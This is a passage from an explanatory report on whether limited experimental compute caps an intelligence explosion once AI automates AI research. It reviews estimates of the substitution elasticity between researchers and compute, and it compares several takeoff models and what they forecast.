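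Agents can also partly make up for weak taste by doing very many runs. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They used 14,000 hours on H200 chips and beat the human best of 2,990 steps, reaching 2,930. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, but the human record was 2,600 by then. This approach is possible at the speedrun's scale, but a company could not do 10,000 runs near the frontier.

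Some lessons from small experiments are useful at much larger scales. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* counts this kind of transfer as strong evidence that research needs little compute. But the contestants also relied on other people's experiments. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, while ideas invented during the contest sped it up by a factor of 1.6.

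## Has the trade-off between researchers and experiments been measured?

Epoch AI used a σ estimated from factories because nobody had measured one for AI research. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to measure it using the spending of four AI companies, but two versions of their model give opposite results. One gives a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes and remove the ceiling on speed. The other gives −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

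### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu worked backwards from what companies bought. They assume that a company gets whatever research effort it wants as cheaply as possible. It then adjusts its mix of staff and compute until another dollar buys the same amount of extra effort from either. With the CES function, this implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

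K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the cost of an employee and p is the price of a unit of compute. σ is the slope of a line and measures how strongly compute per employee responds when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

Suppose wages stay the same and the price of compute halves. At a σ of 0.5, the company buys 41% more compute per employee, so its compute bill per employee falls by 29%. At a σ of 1, it buys twice as much and the bill stays the same. At a σ of 2, it buys four times as much and the bill doubles. So when an input gets cheaper, a company spends a smaller share of its budget on it if the two inputs are complements, and a larger share if they are substitutes.

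The method doesn't require a measure of progress, which is an advantage because those measures are poor. It requires wages, prices and quantities, and AI companies publish few of these. Whitfill and Wu covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the periods they list add up to only 25.

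| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), then job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Salary is 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company was probably using | Renting costs about as much as owning |
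| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | A year without a major release matches the year before |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | The ratio is the same for every company and year |

The one-third comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Whitfill and Wu call research compute their coarsest variable.

The equation also includes a separate constant for each company. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as DeepMind always using more compute per employee than Anthropic, so the estimate relies on how each company changed over time.

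### One added control reverses the answer

The first regression uses raw compute and gives the σ of 2.58. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies increased their compute per employee proportionally more than this relative price fell.

The second regression replaces K with E, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Since the cost of such an experiment rises with the size of training runs, the equation gains a term for training compute, T:

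ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

This version estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so Whitfill and Wu interpret the result as zero. But with the larger standard error, the 95% range extends to 0.72, which includes the factory figure of 0.7. So even if we accept this version of the model, we can't use it to distinguish perfect complements from the moderate ones that Epoch AI assumed.

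An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose that wages stay constant, compute halves in price, training runs become eight times as large and the company gives each employee four times as much compute. The company is spending a larger share of its budget on compute, which has become cheaper, so compute and labour look like substitutes, with a σ of 2. But an experiment that uses 1% of a training run's compute now needs eight times as much compute, so it costs four times as much and each employee can run only half as many. Measured in experiments, the company is spending a larger share of its budget on something that has become more expensive, so experiments and labour look like complements, with a σ of 0.5.

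A commenter in an online discussion of the work offered much the same explanation, and Whitfill agreed. The commenter added that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, so the case that researchers and compute are complements was weaker than expected.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions in several ways:

| Version | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
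|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which are probably too small in most rows because the method used to calculate them works poorly with only four companies. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and labour weak complements.

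### The missing variation in experiments

The near-frontier result comes from data in which the number of near-frontier experiments, E, is the same for every company in every year. E is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, and Whitfill and Wu set research compute to a third of training compute. More years of the same data would not fix this problem, and Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

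The problem is worse than the footnote suggests. K is always a third of T, so once the regression controls for T, K/H can vary only with the number of staff. The regression then tests whether, in years when wages were high relative to compute prices, a company had fewer staff than its training runs would predict. It found no such pattern, so σ came out near zero, but this is very little evidence about the trade-off between researchers and experiments.

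A σ of zero, taken literally, also contradicts the data. If staff and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements, a company with a constant number of experiments would have no reason to hire anyone. But Cunningham and colleagues report that, by Whitfill and Wu's own headcounts, the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The conflict might have shown up in the coefficient on training compute, which the model requires to equal 1 − σ, but the published tables include only σ.

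When they first posted the work online, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the near-frontier version. They reasoned that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute as a control should not change σ, though they warned that this argument was far from conclusive. In these data, training compute is also used to calculate the regression's outcome variable, so adding it as a control could easily change σ even if the raw-compute version were correct. The near-frontier estimate should therefore carry very little weight, even if the idea behind it has merit.

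### Problems with the raw-compute estimate

The raw-compute estimate uses the same made-up assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as final training runs. One commenter calculated that the estimate implies OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, whereas the assumption implies 75%. Part of this gap may come from definitions, since much of what OpenAI counts as training may really be experiments.

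Whitfill replied that a wrong ratio does not by itself bias the slope. If true research compute is always 30 times the imputed figure, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope is wrong only if the error changes along with relative prices. That is a fair answer, but relative prices changed steadily for a decade, while AI companies went from publishing papers to serving hundreds of millions of users. The ratio of experiments to training probably changed over that period too. The true σ is above 2.58 if the ratio rose and below 2.58 if it fell.

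Wages relative to compute prices, compute per employee and the size of training runs all rose over the period, so they would be correlated even if none of them affected the others. The 27 observations therefore contain much less information than 27 independent ones would. In the version that starts in 2020, the raw-compute estimate is less than one standard error above 1.

#### Software makes compute cheaper too

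Another objection was that if better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, useful compute became cheaper even faster than chip prices suggest. Whitfill agreed that this made the raw-compute estimate wrong. He reran the regression assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and got 0.89, which matches the paper's estimate with different compute prices. The near-frontier version doesn't change, because efficiency cancels out of E.

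Whitfill's correction seems incomplete because it adjusts only the price of useful compute. Better software lowers that price, but it also increases the amount of useful compute per employee. If we assume steady trends throughout, adjusting for both moves σ from 2.58 towards 1 but can't take it below 1. Combining the two published estimates this way gives a σ of about 1.5, so compute and labour would still be substitutes. The exact figure may not matter much for an explosion if experiments get cheaper as fast as AI researchers do.

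#### Which way the causation runs

High wages may not be the reason companies bought more compute. If researchers learn to make better use of chips, a company has good reason to pay them more and to buy them more chips. Wages and compute per employee would then rise together even if researchers and chips could not replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, something that affects wages but shouldn't otherwise affect the mix of compute and staff. They used local wages for skilled workers, and the results barely changed. But their model has a separate constant for each company, so they couldn't use the lasting wage gap between London and San Francisco, as Oberfield and Raval could with American regions. They had to rely on changes in local wages over a few years, and those wages may have risen along with everything else. In the near-frontier version,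 local wages are also a rather weak predictor of relative prices, just below the usual threshold for trusting this method.

#### Do companies minimise costs?

The method fails if companies don't choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips at the prices Whitfill and Wu used. A commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by only 18%, yet the company spends more on chips. From these guesses, the commenter estimated that Anthropic's spending was a factor of nine away from the cheapest mix in the Cobb-Douglas case.

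Whitfill replied that OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute would reduce the factor to about 3.5, but accepted the general point. Hiring very quickly is costly in itself, and large buyers of chips may get discounts, so companies may not base their decisions on average wages and rental prices. The commenter gave other plausible explanations: much of employees' pay is in shares whose value has risen sharply, some compute came through deals with investors such as Amazon, and companies may buy chips for future customers or to prepare for automated research. Whitfill suggested that adding the previous year's staff numbers to the regression could correct for some of this.

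#### No AI labour in the data

The study assumes that AI did no research work before 2025, so it contains no examples of the AI labour it is meant to help us understand. It also treats all employees as identical, as Whitfill acknowledged, so it can't show how much less compute a company would need if its researchers were faster or better than anyone it could hire.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the study's findings "inconclusive". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. They say the limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments need to grow that fast. Even that conditional conclusion comes more from the model than from the companies' behaviour,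 because of how Whitfill and Wu constructed the data.

### Experiments that would measure it directly

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomise both the labour and the experimental compute that teams receive. With randomisation, a team would get more resources by chance rather than because its research was going well.

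Varying the amount of labour between projects is expensive with human teams, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper alternative. A company can give one project a single agent and another a hundred, which would be hard to do with people. AI labour is also the kind of labour the argument concerns. However, today's agents may have worse research taste than future ones, so experiments with them might understate how much labour can do.

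The table shows the research effort that the CES function predicts, relative to today's, if compute and labour matter equally at the start:

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.71 (the factory figure) | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | 0.46 |

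A sceptic would expect extra agents to stop helping fairly soon, and a team that lost 90% of its compute to slow down by three-quarters or more. An advocate would expect progress to keep rising with the number of agents, perhaps tenfold with a hundred times the labour. Doubling a team would reveal almost nothing about σ unless σ is close to zero, so the experiment needs large changes in labour or compute. Cutting compute to a tenth costs much less than increasing labour tenfold. It gives the same information because, in this function, σ affects only how much the ratio of labour to compute matters.

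Cunningham and colleagues' easiest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The third answer is useful because researchers may duplicate each other's work, so doubling both may less than double progress. If a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from either change alone, the two gains multiply to 1.69. An answer above 1.69 for doubling both suggests that researchers and compute are complements, and an answer below it suggests that they are substitutes.

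Such a survey could detect only very strong complements. At the factory figure of 0.71, the gains from doubling each input separately multiply to 1.9, while doubling both together gives 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about tenfold increases in each input would distinguish the possibilities better, but managers have no experience of such changes, and the researchers Forethought interviewed about a far larger workforce disagreed widely.

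#### Testing the near-frontier argument

Varying labour and compute on a small project would not settle the main disagreement, which is whether progress depends on near-frontier experiments. If agents with few chips made good progress on a tiny model, a sceptic could reply that their experiments were already near the frontier for that project. A study would also have to vary the size of the final training run used to judge the results, while keeping the compute for experiments fixed. Teams should do worse as the final run grows if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, whereas its size should make little difference if small experiments are good enough.

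Ho and Whitfill suggest a related test of how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They acknowledge that doing this at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies could also learn from unplanned changes in how many chips a project has. When OpenAI suddenly moved chips away from its Astra models under its security rules in August 2026, it could have compared progress on the affected projects with progress on others, although the rules also restricted the research itself.

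Better records would help even without an experiment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track the number of researchers, how they divide compute among uses, and the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. They consider all three relatively easy to collect, and suggest that companies could report the last two to governments confidentially. With these figures, Whitfill and Wu could replace their fixed third with real data, including how the number of near-frontier experiments varied. Steady trends and two-way causation would still be a problem.

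### What researchers had tested by late 2026

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside AI companies as future work. No company appears to have published a trial that varies both labour and compute, though several studies of AI agents resemble such a trial in some respects.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares how much of a compute budget coding agents used with how well they scored. Across 312 runs, the correlation was 0.55 when comparing only runs with the same agent and model. The extra compute may not have caused the higher scores, because the agents chose how much to use, and one whose search is going well may simply continue. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute.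 Among runs that used more than three-quarters of the budget, the correlation was only 0.12, which could reflect either diminishing returns or the fact that those runs used such similar shares of the budget.

*TasteVal* (2026) holds compute fixed instead. An AI researcher gets 40 hours on one H100 chip, to use within 120 hours, and decides which experiments to run, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. This separates research taste from programming skill, and comparing researchers on the same budget shows how much results improve with better choices. Converting that improvement into compute would also require varying the budget to measure how many extra chip-hours a weaker researcher needs to match a stronger one.

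*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which experimenters can set the budget to any level while keeping the rest of the task fixed. The agent pays from this budget to generate data and to train and evaluate models, and the environment stops any training run in progress when the money runs out. Assigning budgets at random would show how much compute helps an agent of a given quality. Repeating this with different numbers of agents would give an estimate of σ, though only for models small enough to train many times.

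METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun compares people and agents by the total cost of an improvement, which includes both labour and experiments. This comparison can show when agents become cheaper than people, but not whether the next dollar would be better spent on more agents or more experiments.

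## How do take-off models treat the constraint, and what do they forecast?

A take-off model uses assumptions about researchers, chips and ideas to forecast how quickly AI will improve once it does much of its own research. Although much of the dispute is about experiments, several models leave them out, and the rest handle them in very different ways.

### A model in which everything grows

An early formal model of take-off came from Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The answer is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the better AI. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though anything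 from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The speed is how quickly the effective compute of the largest training run grows:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

All three factors grow in the model, because researchers find better algorithms, chips improve and companies spend more. If people did all the work, crossing the best-guess distance would take about 12 years. If AI automates a growing share of research and of the wider economy, it takes about five. Across simulations with many different inputs, the median is 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and a tenth take more than 12.5.

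The model combines labour across tasks using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. AI takes over the tasks one by one, and those it can't yet do hold back the rest. Davidson's short summary does not list a limited supply of experiments among the model's main assumptions. This omission matters less than it would if the number of chips were fixed, because the model's stock of chips grows, which would ease a shortage of experiments.

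The model does limit how far AI alone can raise economic output. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour would raise it only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. Davidson was much more optimistic about software. He expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, mainly because such AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

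That argument depends on what counts as research effort. If experiments stay the same and carry equal weight with labour, ten times the labour raises research effort 3.2-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case and 2.4-fold at ρ = −0.4. A year could still bring two or three doublings instead of one, though far fewer than ten.

### Fixed chips and no ceiling

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what happens after full automation if the stock of chips stays fixed. They combine labour and experimental compute in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so they assume there is no ceiling on how far added labour can speed up research. The constraint enters through two other parameters, the initial speed of automated research and the returns to research.

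Davidson and Houlden base their starting speed on the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which 30 copies replace each researcher and think 30 times as fast. They assume that 30 copies working in parallel are worth only 30^0.6 researchers, because some work is duplicated, while the extra thinking speed counts in full. Experiments supply half of the effort, so the copies speed up research by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by 5.5, which multiply to about 15. Estimates based on researchers' guesses ran from about 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

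That caution partly allows for a bottleneck. With the same effective labour, a CES function gives a starting speed of 7.5 at ρ = −0.2 and 4.3 at ρ = −0.4. So the median starting speed is about what one would expect if experiments and labour were mild complements, even though the formula treats them as Cobb-Douglas.

Their median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They define r to include labour's share of research, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the terms used earlier, where the threshold with equal weights is 2, their median would be 2.4. They started from an estimate of about 4 and lowered it to 3 for slower growth in experiment compute, to 1.7 for the loss of access to ever-larger hardware, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen before full automation arrives. The first two cuts, which follow from chips being fixed, removed more than half of the original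 estimate. As in Eth and Davidson's report, the size of the cuts is largely a judgement.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows. They estimated that this limit is 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates by comparing AI training with human learning and guessing how far human learning is from the optimum. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

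The simulations give these results:

| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. Making three years of progress in one year without new chips therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

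The starting speed alone would produce almost the same one-year results, so they are weak evidence about acceleration. Under the assumed range of starting speeds, there is a 60% chance that research starts at least six times as fast as today and a 17% chance that it starts at least 20 times as fast, which is what ten years of progress in one year requires. If every simulation stayed at its starting speed, the results would be 60% and 17% instead of 57% and 18%. Some runs speed up and others slow down, and over a year the two roughly cancel out. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month figures, because ten years of progress in four months would need software to improve 60 times as fast as today, well beyond any of the starting speeds.

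#### Davidson's estimate with bottlenecks

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson drops the assumption that ρ is 0 and says that value is probably a bit too high. The note gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. Davidson defines such an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

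Davidson and Houlden reckon that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is five years of progress in one. To achieve it, software would have to improve about ten times as fast as it has recently. At ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, just reaching that speed takes a thousand times today's labour, and at ρ = −0.4 no amount of labour is enough. The estimate is a tentative judgement, not the output of a simulation. Its wide range seems reasonable, because the answer changes so much across the values of ρ that people seriously defend.

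### When coding is no longer scarce

AI 2027 forecast a faster take-off. Davidson and Houlden estimate that its median scenario has about six years of progress happening in the eight months after AI can do all the coding, and about ten years in 13 months. They calculate that their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of a take-off faster than that. The forecasts differ partly because AI 2027 relied less on estimates of r and more on guesses about how long people would need to build the same AI without help.

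The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, followed this with a mathematical model in December 2025, the AI Futures Model. It separates coding from research taste, whereas Davidson and Houlden treat the two as one kind of labour. A CES function combines coding labour with experimental compute to determine how much experimentation a company can do, and taste determines how much the company gains from it. As AI makes coding fast and cheap, additional coding labour helps less and less, so experimental compute and taste become the limits.

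A simplified version shows why taste can matter so much. If C is coding labour and Q is taste, then

Y = Q × [αK^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With unlimited coding, ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, this becomes 5.7 × Q × K. The gains from coding still have the same ceiling, but that ceiling rises in proportion to taste, Q. If Q grows as A^q while K stays fixed, progress keeps accelerating when q × r is above 1.

The earlier condition for experiments that use less compute, a × r > 1, has the same form, because running twice as many experiments has the same effect in the formula as learning twice as much from each. If both happen, the condition is (a + q) × r > 1. At an r of 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency would have to raise what a company learns per chip by about 59%, whether by reducing the compute each experiment needs, choosing experiments better, or both.

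So a fast take-off is possible in this kind of model even when coding and experiments are strong complements, but only if taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Measuring the loop without a formula

Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute as a separate input. Instead of choosing a function to combine it with labour, they multiply elasticities around the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. With chips and human staff fixed, progress accelerates if

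return to research × effect of capability on effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Judging from the effect of doubling training compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency should add about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that the return to research, r, is 1, so those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for progress to accelerate, which is about 15% more effort per point.

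They then make a rough comparison with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

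Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, it would describe people's work, not total research effort, because nobody is running four times as many experiments. With equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, a gain of about 4% per point. But the 9% figure is an average over a period when AI improved a great deal, and the latest points may be worth more than the first. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but was getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future, though they don't forecast a date.

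#### How the loop weakens

In this model, the experiment bottleneck reduces the effect of capability on effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a company that spends efficiently, this effect equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by γ (gamma), which measures how much a more capable AI is worth compared with more copies. They use a scale on which older studies put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, but they warn that these estimates are out of date and combine evidence from different tasks.

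Together, these numbers are quite discouraging for an explosion. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. If labour and experiments are complements, labour also becomes relatively less important as it grows. At ρ = −0.4, labour's share of the contribution to research falls from 50% to 28% when labour grows tenfold, and to 14% when it grows a hundredfold, so each gain in capability adds less to research than the one before.

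The loop can also be strong in one part of AI research and weak in another. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, where checking takes many. Suppose two processes each account for half of an AI system's computing cost, and AI research nearly eliminates the cost of one. The system becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on the improved process adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

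### Two models without experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so it describes what AI labour could do if experiments were never scarce. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the company's same computing power over more tasks without adding AI labour.

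Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combining it with the distribution of task lengths suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After allowing for the growth that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. The efficiency return is 1.07, which is barely enough, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

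Both returns are high enough in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are rough and the simulations only cover the spread of published estimates. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the elasticity of substitution between research tasks would remove only 2%.

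#### The time it takes to go round the loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also holds compute constant and has no separate term for experiments. The paper is about generation time, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. Most models leave this delay out, although a company has to build each improvement into a new system before that system can look for the next one.

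If each trip takes a year, AI makes only ten trips in ten years, so the total improvement is finite however large the finite improvement per trip. The growth curve can become vertical only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. If the first trip takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into a year. But if the second trip takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the curve never becomes vertical.

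With an r of 1.5 and a first doubling that takes a month, the simple law of motion predicted that the tenth doubling would take 1.3 days. If each generation takes at least 30 days, a doubling every 1.3 days would require each new system to be about eight million times as efficient as the last.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall close to zero, because improving the main training process takes months and quicker changes, such as better scaffolding, probably stop yielding gains. A shortage of experiments could also set a minimum generation time. If a worthwhile improvement takes 500 near-frontier experiments and there are only enough chips to run ten a day, a generation takes at least 50 days, however fast the researchers think.

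Ord finds it quite plausible that growth will speed up while automation shortens the loop, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit. Ord doesn't put numbers on this forecast. The steady rate could still be far faster than today's, but it requires each generation to bring the same proportional gain, which a fixed supply of experiments might prevent.

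### If the number of chips can grow

In a real take-off, companies would keep buying chips. In the earlier example, a company got unlimited AI researchers overnight at ρ = −0.4, but its chips were fixed, so the burst of progress faded and its lead was gone within three years. If its chips for experiments triple every year instead, research effort jumps 5.7-fold and then grows as fast as the chips do. Software efficiency eventually goes back to tripling every year, but the company stays about 19 months ahead of where it would have been.

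Steady growth in chips therefore prevents the slowdown without causing an explosion. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual take-off, in which compute grows about 4,000-fold over five years while AI's contribution rises. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was 32%, compared with 17% with fixed chips. They attribute the increase mainly to their other changes to the simulation, a higher r and more room for software to improve.

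For acceleration, the growth of chips itself has to speed up as AI improves. This can happen if better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such linked feedback loops, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt for their own model. Progress accelerates if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

- Better AI does more research.
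- Better AI pays for more training compute and data, which make AI better.
- Better AI pays for more compute for research, both to run experiments and to run AI researchers.

The whole system can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone. If the loops' strengths were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the system would accelerate, although software by itself would not.

Scarce experiments weaken the first loop but not necessarily the third, the economic loop. Once AI does all the research, the only inputs are experiments and AI researchers, and both run on chips. A company that doubles its chips can double both inputs, which doubles research effort however easily one can replace the other (whatever σ is). The economic loop therefore raises the limit that sceptics place on the speed-up.

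How strong would the economic loops need to be if a lack of experiments shut down the first one entirely? Let h be the percentage by which income rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If chips grow in step with income, and if we leave out data and the duplication of effort, the condition simplifies to

h × (1 + r) > 1

If r is 1, h has to be above 0.5, so doubling effective compute would have to raise income by at least 41%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. With effective compute growing roughly tenfold a year, h would be just under 0.5. This is very weak evidence, because revenue also grows as people get used to AI, and investors have paid for most of the chips so far. For the economy as a whole, h appears to be much smaller. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their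 firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

The economic loops are also slower because they require building chip factories, power plants and data centres, which people may oppose. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Growth in the stock of chips may also have to slow if spending on chips grows faster than the economy.

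This explains how Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who made the argument from factories for Epoch AI, can doubt that software alone would take off but still expect a lot from AI. In their view, most of AI's value will come from automating work throughout the economy. If AI does much of that work, output can grow and pay for more chips, so the supply of experiments is no longer fixed. This growth can continue where a software explosion would stall, but it can't go much faster than construction.

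### Why the forecasts differ

| Model | How labour and experiments combine | What carries the constraint | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | CES over tasks, with chips growing | Tasks AI can't yet do | Median of 3 years from 20% to full automation |
| Davidson and Houlden | Cobb-Douglas with equal weights | Starting speed and cuts to r | 57% chance of 3 years' progress in one year, 18% chance of 10 |
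| Forethought (Davidson's estimate) | CES, with ρ probably between −0.2 and 0 | ρ | 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year |
| AI Futures Model | CES for coding and experiments, multiplied by taste | Experimental compute and taste | Fast if taste improves quickly enough |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No fixed formula | Falling effect of capability on research | Not self-sustaining in September 2026, but strengthening |
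| Tadepalli | Leaves experiments out | None for experiments | Explosion in 49% of simulations |
| Ord | Leaves experiments out | Generation time | Faster growth, then a steady fast rate, then a plateau |

These forecasts predict different things, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Changing one assumption at a time within a model gives a better idea of which ones matter.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, three years of progress in one year means improving software six times as fast as today. If we replace their Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function and keep the weights equal, software cannot improve that fast when ρ is below about −0.39, however high r is. For ten years of progress in one year, the cut-off is about −0.23. With the factory figure of −0.4, both of their headline probabilities would therefore fall to roughly zero, unless experiments also needed less compute or became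 more informative.

If the ceiling is high, the returns to research (r) matter a great deal. With their median starting speed of 8, the first year brings four years of progress if r is 1, but only about one if r is 0.4, the bottom of their range.

Tadepalli's result would also change a lot if the model included a fixed supply of experiments. Suppose experiments enter through a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, and experimental compute has historically grown as fast as research staff. An explosion would then require an efficiency return above 2 instead of 1. Judging by the return's published range, only about 8% of the simulations would exceed 2, compared with the 49% that currently produce an explosion. Even without a hard ceiling, including experiments makes more difference than most of the uncertainties the model covers.

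Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is more sensitive to r. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they used the tenfold estimate they also list, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, below their rough figure of 9%. The same observations would then suggest that progress was already self-sustaining, unless the fourfold productivity gain is as exaggerated as they suspect.

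The pace of automation makes the most difference in Davidson's 2023 model, where it shortens the best-guess take-off from 12 years to five. It can't explain much of the disagreement about what happens after full automation, the point at which Davidson and Houlden start. From that point, the strength of the constraint matters more than r, because even a very high r can't produce a fast take-off if the ceiling is low enough. Better measurements of r would therefore mostly help settle disagreements among people who already think the constraint is weak.

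## What does the speed-up inside AI companies in 2026 show?

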